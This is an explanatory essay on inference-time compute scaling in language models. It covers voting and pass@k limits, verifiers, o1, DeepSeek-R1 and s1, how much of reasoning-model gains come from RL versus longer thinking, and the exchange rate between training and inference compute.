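The gains from voting soon run out. Minerva had reached 97% of its final accuracy after 64 samples on MATH and after 16 on GSM8K. A proof in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) explains why. Suppose the model's most probable answer leads the runner-up by a margin δ, so that answers with probabilities of 50% and 20% give δ = 0.3. Over n samples, the leader's margin in votes is a sum of n independent terms, each equal to +1, 0 or −1, with an average of δ. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this sum is zero or less is at most

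e^(−nδ²/2)

With δ = 0.3 and 100 samples, the limit is about 1%. As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes almost certain to return the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, voting over thousands of attempts reduces its chance of success from 30% to almost zero. The score on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most probable answer is correct.

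### Repeated sampling and pass@k

With a verifier, such as a program's test suite, one correct attempt is enough. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies the formula to four problems of different difficulty.

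| p | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

The chance of solving each problem rises from near zero to near certainty as the number of attempts grows roughly a hundredfold. The average rises much more evenly, by about 24 points for each tenfold increase after the first ten attempts, because harder problems start to be solved as the easier ones approach certainty. This is one way to get a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Because the problems differ in difficulty, a benchmark's average score can't be used as p in the formula. The average p here is 2.8%, which would wrongly predict 94% after 100 attempts.

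Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this on real problems. (The lead researcher, Bradley Brown, is not the poker researcher.) They call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. For most models and tasks, coverage c roughly followed

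c = exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative constants. The fit was looser than for training laws. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so a better model needed fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor.

Several attempts by a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt by a stronger model. With the same supporting software, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite when given five attempts at each, for $10.80 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.0% with one attempt at each, for $39.

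Repeated sampling improved even very weak models. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts per problem. Some of that gain is probably luck, since a sample counts as correct if its final answer matches, even if the reasoning is wrong. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva solutions to problems where only one of 256 attempts had the right answer, and estimated that about 30% of those solutions used faulty reasoning. On competitive programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts.

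### Why samples need a verifier

Coverage tells a lab that a correct answer is somewhere in the pile, but a user needs the system to pick it out. Choosing an attempt at random gives accuracy p, however many attempts there are. An imperfect verifier also sets a ceiling. If it accepts every correct attempt and a fraction f of the wrong ones, a randomly chosen accepted attempt is correct with probability

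p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

For p = 1% and f = 5%, this is about 17%. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts k, because extra sampling increases correct answers and convincing wrong ones in the same proportion.

Brown and colleagues found on MATH that extra attempts raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, much more than they raised the accuracy of the final answer. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried voting, a scoring model and a combination of the two to choose the final answer. Over the same increase in attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

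Even automatic tests can be poor verifiers. The team found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Of the 122 programming contest problems they checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

### The o1 announcement

By mid-2024, more inference compute produced large and steady gains where a good verifier existed, but the gains soon levelled off elsewhere. OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, improved steadily with more inference compute without an outside verifier to choose among its answers.

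The announcement's two charts plot AIME accuracy against training compute and against inference compute, and accuracy rises fairly smoothly in both. The training compute in the first chart is for RL, not pre-training. Both charts show pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, so the second curve reflects more thinking within one attempt rather than voting or choosing among many attempts.

OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so readers could not tell how much compute the company had used, how many orders of magnitude the curves covered or how much compute a given score required. They could compare the slopes only if they assumed that both axes had the same scale.

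In the scores published with the charts, voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's result on the 2024 AIME from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single attempt. That gap reflects both RL and longer thinking.

OpenAI also reported results from repeated sampling at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A version of o1 with further training in programming competed with a limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection method chose the submissions from a larger pool, compared with an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. In that test, the competition's grader acted as the verifier.

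Members of the o1 team told Sequoia Capital that years of earlier research had included setbacks and failed methods. They had wanted a model that could notice a mistake and try another approach, and had discussed how to build in that behaviour. When they let the model think for longer as a baseline, the behaviour appeared even though they hadn't designed it. Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers, said he became convinced when a new model beat their specialised maths systems and its chains of thought showed it stopping to correct itself.

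### DeepSeek-R1 and s1

OpenAI didn't publish its method, so other groups tried to reproduce the result. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, below o1's 77.3%.

DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training reinforced those that scored above average. Noam Brown points out in his lecture that accuracy and answer length rose together during this training. DeepSeek did not have to tell the model to write more, because longer reasoning earned higher scores and RL therefore reinforced it.

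In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest recipe that would reproduce a curve like o1's. They collected 1,000 difficult and varied questions, with chains of thought written by a Google reasoning model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate them, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. To shorten the model's thinking, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking stage, which made it answer at once. They lengthened its thinking by replacing that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model produced it. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it reread the question and found the third.

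Accuracy rose with thinking time on all three benchmarks. On AIME 2024, forcing the model to continue by adding "Wait" raised its score from 50% to 57%, but the curve had flattened by the sixth "Wait", and adding too many could send the model into repetitive loops. The AIME gain is weak evidence by itself because it amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. The evidence is stronger at shorter lengths, where cutting the thinking short clearly lowered accuracy.

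Longer answers aren't always better. When the team sampled repeatedly and kept only answers below a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that a short chain of thought often means the model took the right approach from the start, while a long one may contain mistakes and corrections. Comparing long answers with short ones doesn't test inference-time scaling, which is the claim that more compute on the same problem improves accuracy.

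### Serial, parallel and search-based scaling

These methods use inference compute in different ways. In serial scaling, each step can use the results of earlier ones, as in a chain of thought. In parallel scaling, the model makes separate attempts and the system combines them or selects one, as in majority voting. Search-based scaling does some of both by exploring several partial solutions, scoring them and using more compute on the promising ones, as AlphaGo Zero does with moves.

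Serial thinking can correct and extend earlier work, but it takes time because the model must produce the tokens in order. The text also has to fit within the model's context window, the maximum amount it can process at once, and each new token takes more computation as the text grows. Parallel attempts can run simultaneously and each stays short, but they repeat a lot of work, and there must be a way to choose the answer. Search can avoid some of that repetition if unfinished work can be evaluated, which is easier for a Go position than for a partial proof.

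Muennighoff and colleagues argue that serial scaling is more effective, because voting over 64 attempts by the original Qwen model did not match s1. That test doesn't compare the two methods fairly, since only s1 had trained on the 1,000 examples. When they later applied different methods to s1 itself, a tree search guided by a scoring model scaled better than longer thinking. In the longest serial setting, the model's answers to 12 of the 30 AIME problems overran the context window, and accuracy dropped sharply. Labs can also combine the methods, as OpenAI did when it added voting to o1.

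### From seconds to days

According to Noam Brown's lecture, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. By 2026, days or weeks of work were possible with scaffolds, software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and carries its work from one call to the next. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also mentions systems in which several agents share a task.

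One day is 8,640 times as long as ten seconds. The increase in compute could be larger or smaller, because agents can work in parallel, models use different amounts of compute per token, and some of the time is spent waiting for tools. No published curve covers the same model from a few seconds to several weeks.

Long runs also slow down research. In the 2025 Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that if a model thinks for three weeks, researchers need at least three weeks to evaluate it before they can plan the next experiment. They can run some experiments in parallel, but not those that depend on earlier results. He called this the strongest case for expecting slower AI progress.

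### Why this regularity came second

Noam Brown's main explanation is that early language models were too weak. He told Latent Space that reasoning methods would have barely helped GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and compared using them on it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The PaLM results support him, since a chain of thought slightly hurt the smallest model and tripled the score of the largest. But his explanation applies mainly to serial reasoning, because repeated sampling with a perfect verifier helped even Pythia-160M on mathematics.

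Weak models also can't explain the whole delay. PaLM and GPT-3 were already gaining a lot from a chain of thought by early 2022, more than two years before o1. Latent Space suggests that o1 needed a base model at the level of GPT-4, but describes this as an untested hypothesis. By 2025, the model didn't have to be enormous, since s1 succeeded with 32 billion parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues think that pre-training on trillions of tokens had already given their model the ability to reason, and that the 1,000 examples only activated it. If so, success depended on how much the base model had learned, which is only partly a matter of size.

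The lack of a general method better explains the period from 2022 to 2024. Search in Go relied on the rules of the game, and the poker technique relied on having two players with opposed interests and a manageable number of hidden hands. Chain-of-thought prompting and voting were general, but prompting offered little control over the amount of thinking, and the gains from voting leveled off within about 100 samples. RL on long chains of thought removed both limits. Brown had expected the idea to take a long time, though it looks simple in hindsight. He credits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with persuading him that it might not be so hard.

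Pre-training also gave labs less reason to look elsewhere, because it was improving models predictably and a lab could test its plans on small runs first. The history of poker AI suggests that such steady progress can hold back a field even when its researchers know about search. Poker researchers spent years enlarging blueprints before planning during play brought a much bigger improvement. Brown recalls that many OpenAI researchers were interested in reasoning and RL mainly because they expected to run out of training data before they ran out of compute. Their main aim was to learn more from the same data rather than to scale inference compute. He also describes a colleague who left for a competing lab before o1's release and had not thought the work especially important. That lab changed its research agenda after o1 was announced.

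Much of this account comes from one researcher who helped build o1, and the published experiments test only its claim about weak models. The account and the experiments are consistent with base models first becoming good enough to benefit from longer reasoning, and labs then taking about two more years to find a training method that used it well. Easy gains from pre-training probably lengthened that search, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

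## What reinforcement learning adds and what longer thinking adds

A reasoning model differs from its base model in that it has had RL training and writes far more tokens on each task. A lab pays for the RL once but for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model, so it matters how much of the improvement comes from each.

Figures from late 2026 suggest that better pre-training explains little of the improvement in the first reasoning models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on RL. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's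 *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists several OpenAI models' losses beside their scores on AECI, the capability index in Anthropic's reply.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but gained only 10 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the 22-point gain to RL. That may be right, but o3 also thinks for much longer than GPT-4o, and the index doesn't separate the two effects.

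The losses are imperfect evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small and that Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The losses are also less useful for separating causes in newer models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, so a comparison between a 2025 model and a late-2026 one includes a large improvement in pre-training.

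### Comparing models at the same number of tokens

In October 2025, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, proposed a way to separate RL from longer thinking using public data. He took Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and compared it with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which users call Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Sonnet 3.6 was the model from which Anthropic had trained Sonnet 3.7. The method has three steps:

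1. Plot Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it writes, on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Read off the score that this line gives at the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used.
3. Count the gap between that score and Sonnet 3.6's actual score as the gain from RL. The rest of the climb, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, is the gain from longer thinking.

He did this for MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH), GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME exam). The gains are in percentage points.

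| Benchmark | Gain at equal token count | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, Sonnet 3.7's longest chains of thought had about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's answers. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token count, and 30 times the tokens adds 28 points, then each doubling adds nearly 6. The gain from RL at equal length was therefore about the same as the gain from doubling the number of tokens.

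Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to argue that RL and longer thinking each contributed about half of the gain. They measured RL's share by comparing Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off to Sonnet 3.6. But as they noted, Sonnet 3.7 still reasoned in its visible answer with thinking off, and wrote about twice as many tokens. On MATH level 5, that doubling alone would account for about 6 points, so they attributed some of the gain from length to RL.

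Ord's straight line causes a smaller error in the other direction. Scores can't fall below zero, so near the bottom the true curve flattens out above the line. The line therefore underestimates Sonnet 3.7's score at short lengths, which makes the RL gain look too small. This affects OTIS Mock AIME most. Ord tried S-shaped curves there, and the gain from more tokens was still much larger than the gain from RL.

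The later loss data make the assumption about Sonnet 3.6 look reasonable. oaoage reports that Sonnets 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pre-training loss, while their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. Any hidden improvement to Sonnet 3.7's pre-training would strengthen the conclusion, because RL would then have produced even less of the gain at equal length. However, Anthropic had already post-trained Sonnet 3.6, so it was not strictly a base model, and the comparison leaves out whatever that training added.

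The RL gain in this comparison also includes the effect of any other training between the two models, so it is unclear how much comes from RL itself. Labs often train a model on synthetic reasoning text before RL begins, a stage called mid-training. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, summarises a podcast discussion in which Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra estimated that mid-training already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final RL version. The s1 experiment is consistent with this, since 1,000 worked examples were enough to make a model benefit from longer thinking without any RL of its own.

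### Two slopes in the o1 charts

The Sonnet comparison covers one round of RL training. To decide whether to run a bigger one, a lab needs to know how performance changes as RL compute grows. Ord estimated this from the two AIME charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, one for RL compute and one for inference compute.

The compute axes have no numbers, but Ord argued that each covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the later paper version of his essay, reproduces a version of the chart that OpenAI published in 2025 with relative compute marked on the axes. It confirms the factor of 100 in both charts, so comparing their slopes no longer depends on guessing the scale.

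Over that range, he reads the results as follows:

- 100 times the inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per order of magnitude.
- 100 times the RL compute raises it from about 33% to about 66%, or roughly 16 points per order of magnitude.

He describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. With slopes of 15 and 30, multiplying RL compute by R adds 15 × log₁₀(R) points and multiplying inference compute by I adds 30 × log₁₀(I). The two gains are equal when

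log₁₀(R) = 2 × log₁₀(I), so R = I²

A lab therefore needs 10,000 times the RL compute to match the effect of 100 times the inference compute, and about 10 times the RL compute to match the effect of 3 times the inference compute.

The ratio of the slopes is an exponent in this formula, so a small error in reading the charts changes the result a lot. The rounded endpoints above give a ratio of 60/33, or about 1.8, which would reduce the 10,000 to roughly 4,000. The table shows how much RL compute would have to grow under other ratios.

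| Inference slope ÷ RL slope | To match 10× inference | To match 100× inference | To match 1,000× inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 1,000× | 32,000× |
| 1.8 | 63× | 4,000× | 250,000× |
| 2 | 100× | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

Ord uses the bottom right-hand figure to claim that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to match one step between GPT generations. He assumes that such a step is equivalent to using 1,000 times as much inference compute. Under the same assumption, with a ratio of 1.5, RL compute would have to grow about 32,000-fold.

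### Checks on o3 and GPT-5

The best check on the RL slope is a chart in the launch video for o3. It shows accuracy on another version of AIME over three orders of magnitude of RL compute during o1's training, then one more during o3's. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude, which is close to the slope in the first chart. The range is 100 times wider, so misreading the chart is less likely to change the result. But both charts cover only OpenAI models on mathematics exams.

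Ord also compared two finished models, o1 and o3. OpenAI said that with o3 it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The rule predicts that ten times the RL compute should improve performance about as much as using three times the tokens, and OpenAI's chart of performance against tokens showed o3 matching o1 with about a third as many. The comparison isolates the effect of RL compute fairly well because the two models had nearly the same pre-training loss, although OpenAI may also have improved its training tasks or methods between them.

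The check on GPT-5 is weaker. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance. The rule predicts this if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but he gives no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the result is consistent with the rule but doesn't test it.

There is more evidence for the inference slope. Sonnet 3.7 also gained at a rate of about 60 points per 100-fold increase in inference compute on OTIS Mock AIME, and several OpenAI reasoning models gained at about the same rate on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On some other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. If the inference slope is lower on a task, the ratio is lower too, unless RL also helps less there. As far as he knows, OpenAI has not published RL training curves for tasks outside mathematics, so the ratio of two comes from one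 kind of exam.

### Why RL might improve models more slowly

Ord connects the shallow RL slope to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, every token gives the model something to predict. In RL, a long attempt may produce only a single score, and he estimates that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP. But this doesn't fully explain the slope, because if RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic axis but be just as steep. The curve would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

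Lengthening chains of thought could have that effect. During R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a lab with 100 times the compute can run only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by only half that amount for each tenfold increase in compute.

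This would account for a factor of two if accuracy follows the logarithm of the number of steps, which is a guess. It also suggests that a lab could avoid the slowdown by keeping attempts short, though its model would then get less practice at long reasoning.

If o1's chains of thought grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the improvement along the RL curve in the o1 chart came from longer thinking. RL at a fixed token budget would then improve the model even more slowly than the rule implies.

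### Better RL methods

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, adding that compute is often more efficient than adding RL. It also agrees that RL helps with new tasks largely by letting the model make good use of longer outputs, and it finds little evidence that RL lets the model do more reasoning steps within each forward pass.

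It expresses more doubt about the figure of 10,000. The slopes come from a few points on charts without axis numbers, and scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders can't see. The chart with relative labels addresses the lack of axis numbers, and the o3 curve adds more points, but neither shows how another lab's methods scale.

The stronger objection is that the slope depends on the RL method. Epoch AI cites a study of RL scaling in which a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled while its inference slope stayed the same, 100 times the RL compute would match 100 times the inference compute, and the 10,000-to-100 rule would overstate the RL compute needed by a factor of 100.

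One comparison is limited evidence for such a large correction. Epoch AI notes that the study used much less compute than o1 or o3, and the improvement is relative to GRPO. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the method it used for o1, and that method may already have had some of the same advantages. Still, the rule requires the RL slope to be a fixed property of language models, and the result shows that it isn't.

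When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL used such a small share of training compute that the company had little to gain from making it efficient. Epoch AI thinks that better methods, and especially better and more varied training tasks, have probably raised the slope since then. It also notes that labs have put much of their effort into applying RL to new kinds of work instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and programming. A curve for one mathematics exam would not show those gains.

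Ord argues against a large hidden improvement by pointing out that other leading labs' reasoning models were roughly level with OpenAI's in late 2025, so none of them seemed to be scaling RL much better. This evidence is indirect, because the labs might have used quite different amounts of compute, and it doesn't cover 2026. The rule is best treated as an estimate for OpenAI's first two reasoning models on mathematics. The exact number is less well supported than the finding that, at the time, a tenfold increase in inference compute improved performance more than a tenfold increase in RL compute.

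### Could the earlier model catch up by thinking longer?

Some readers of the essay raised a different objection. Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as an early version of the model. Read literally, the rule implies that the early version would match the finished one if it got 100 times the inference compute. These readers thought this very unlikely. They argued that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so comparing slopes on the straight part of the curves misses the main reason to do RL.

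The o1 results support them, at least where there is no verifier. Even with 64 votes per problem, GPT-4o stayed about 60 points behind a single attempt by o1 on AIME 2024. The two models have the same pre-training loss, so weaker pre-training can't explain the gap. Voting uses compute poorly, and a better method might have helped GPT-4o more, but it would have had to close the whole gap to match o1. With a verifier, the result can be different, as when repeated sampling took DeepSeek's coding model past GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite.

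Ord does not think the early model would catch up. He says RL both improves a model at a fixed reasoning length and "unlocked the ability to productively use much longer chains of thought". In his view, most of the benefit comes from the longer chains, so a lab that invests in RL still has to pay for them each time someone uses the model. He was arguing against people who treated RL as a one-off cost that makes a model smarter at the same running cost.

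This makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. The MATH level 5 comparison includes Sonnet 3.6 with short answers and Sonnet 3.7 with both short and long ones, but not Sonnet 3.6 with 30 times the tokens. If those extra tokens would have added 5 points, then training was worth 6 points with short answers and 29 with long ones, while longer thinking was worth 5 points before training and 28 after it. Most of the 34-point improvement would then depend on having both changes, with no unique way to divide it between them. The 82% is a fair estimate of how much of the gain disappears if the finished model has to be brief, but not of how much a lab could have gained without RL.

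The critics' point also matters for forecasts, because if each round of RL lets a model make use of even longer thinking, more RL can keep extending what models can do even when it adds little at a fixed length of thinking. In the October essay, Ord wrote that labs "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". In the November paper, he changed this to "may be losing" and expected "another jump or two" from RL instead of one.

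A rise in tokens per task doesn't always mean that a model needs more thinking to do the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible reasons for the rise. A model may be using more compute relative to the cost of having a person do the same task, or it may be taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. The MATH and AIME comparisons avoid this problem because the questions stay the same, but it does affect claims about agents, since newer models attempt jobs that older ones could not finish.

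Longer thinking can also produce training data. A lab can collect a model's best long answers, check them, and train the next model to imitate them, much as AlphaGo Zero trained its network to match the results of search. The next model would then do some of what now takes extra tokens directly from its weights. How long extra thinking stays expensive depends partly on how quickly this happens and how quickly inference prices fall.

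### Thinking for longer than in training

RL can teach a model to use longer chains of thought, but how far longer thinking helps depends on whether the model can go well beyond the lengths it practised. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this ability compute extrapolation. Suppose a model's longest chains of thought during RL had 100,000 tokens. With compute extrapolation, its performance keeps improving beyond that length, but without it, performance stops improving at about 100,000 tokens, even if the model is allowed a million. The same distinction applies to other methods a model learns in training, such as dividing a task among several agents.

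Tillman sets the limit N so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use at most N FLOP each. If the limit were the longest attempt in training, the definition would depend on rare cases. In his example, nearly every training task uses 10¹⁷ FLOP, but one uses 10²¹. A model is unlikely to learn much from that single task, so success at 10²¹ FLOP should still count as extrapolation. The large task uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary ones, so it falls within the excluded 1% only if there are at least about a million ordinary tasks.

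Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. One is the ceiling, the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves until it uses 20 times N and then levels off has a ceiling of 20. Tillman thinks many models will have ceilings of 1,000 to 1,000,000, or no ceiling.

The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, then for a larger amount of compute C the slope is the number p for which

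actual performance = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

For example, suppose a model scores 40% at N and the trend predicts 70% at ten times N. If it scores 55% instead, p is 0.5, because it achieved half the predicted gain. A p of 1 means the old trend continues, and a p of 0 means the extra compute adds nothing. He expects p to fall as C moves further from N.

Tillman believes that o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that labs began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this because labs don't publish how much compute they use on each training task. Even if a model's performance keeps rising with more compute, the compute may still be below that amount.

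The s1 experiment is consistent with the first half of this claim, since forcing the model to keep thinking soon stopped helping. But s1 was trained to imitate written examples, not with RL, so it is only a rough guide to how o1 or R1 behaves.

For recent models, the best indirect evidence is how long they work. A model can't learn from an attempt until the attempt ends. A lab that trained only on week-long attempts, one round after another, would therefore get about 50 rounds in a year, compared with the 8,000 steps in R1-Zero's training. Labs can overlap rounds, but most of their training compute probably still goes to much shorter tasks. So an agent that makes useful progress for days is probably working beyond N.

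That doesn't prove that the model itself has learned to extrapolate. Tillman's definition requires the same method in training and in use. A scaffold can keep a job going for a week by splitting it into many short calls, each no longer than the model practised, and the scaffold then accounts for some of the result. To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, a lab would have to test the same model and scaffold at several multiples of N.

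Compute extrapolation probably works best where a model can check its progress, as in mathematics or breaking into a computer system. Where it can't, it has no good way to choose which line of work to continue. Tillman expects teams of agents and better handling of long contexts to bring improvement.

If a model extrapolates well to attempts longer than those it trained on, a lab can train it on short attempts and use extra compute only on the tasks that need it. Otherwise, before users can run tasks ten times longer, the lab has to train the model on attempts ten times longer, which takes about ten times the RL compute for the same number of attempts.

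## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

The rule that 100 times the inference compute matches 10,000 times the RL compute leaves out pre-training, which used most of the training compute of o1 and o3. A lab can often reach the same score by training a model less and using more inference compute per task. The exchange rate between the two is the number of orders of magnitude of per-task inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. At a rate of 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to perform equally well, and at a rate of 2 it needs 100 times.

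Most published estimates lie between 1 and 2. They come from different kinds of evidence, and each holds only over a limited range.

### Curves of equal performance

The exchange rate between training and inference compute is the number of orders of magnitude by which per-task inference compute must rise to keep performance the same for each order of magnitude cut from training compute. On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and per-task inference compute on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, the exchange rate is the steepness of a curve joining points of equal performance.

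These curves are usually L-shaped, nearly vertical on the left and nearly flat along the bottom. The formula that Roberts and colleagues use for repeated attempts shows why:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

This is Hoffmann's formula with an extra term for k attempts, except that L now measures failure on a task. More attempts shrink only the last term, so even a very large k doesn't reduce the penalties for a small model or limited data. More training likewise doesn't reduce the penalty for making few attempts.

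A simplified example shows how quickly the rate can change. Suppose a model has a training penalty of 1 and an inference penalty of 1, and that using ten times as much of either kind of compute halves its penalty. A lab wants to use less training compute while keeping the total penalty at 2.

| Cut in training compute | Training penalty | Inference penalty allowed | Inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
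| 2× | 1.23 | 0.77 | 2.4× |
| 5× | 1.62 | 0.38 | 26× |
| 8× | 1.87 | 0.13 | 880× |
| 10× | 2.00 | 0 | no amount is enough |

The exchange rate between inference and training compute starts at 1 and then rises without limit, so any single number applies to only part of the curve. Extrapolating it far beyond the data is risky.

Some data fit a different shape. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. They related the pass@k score Q to training compute C and the number of attempts k:

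log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k

Without the last term, the curves of equal performance would be straight lines with a constant rate of α/β, counted in attempts. With it, the rate is

(α + δ log k) / (β + δ log C)

Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts help more the more training a model has had, which makes the denominator larger. The rate is therefore lower for better-trained models, and it rises with the number of attempts. They fitted the equation using models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and given at most 32 attempts, and its predictions outside that range were off by about 8% on average. The equation has no plateau, but 32 attempts may be too few to reveal one.

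The position of a curve also depends on how the lab divided its training compute between model size and data. Roberts and colleagues compared models trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each and gave them all the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best compute-optimal model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. The budget allowed about 27 attempts by the small model and about two by the large one. A curve drawn only through compute-optimal models would therefore understate how much training compute repeated attempts can replace.

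### Search and training in Hex

The cleanest measurement comes from Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents used the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to other games, so each combined a neural network with tree search. Jones could separately vary the training compute and the amount of search before each move.

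Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

According to Jones, the two kinds of compute substitute so readily because training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet, while search only has to find a good move in one. Even at a rate near 1, a single move or answer uses only a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run.

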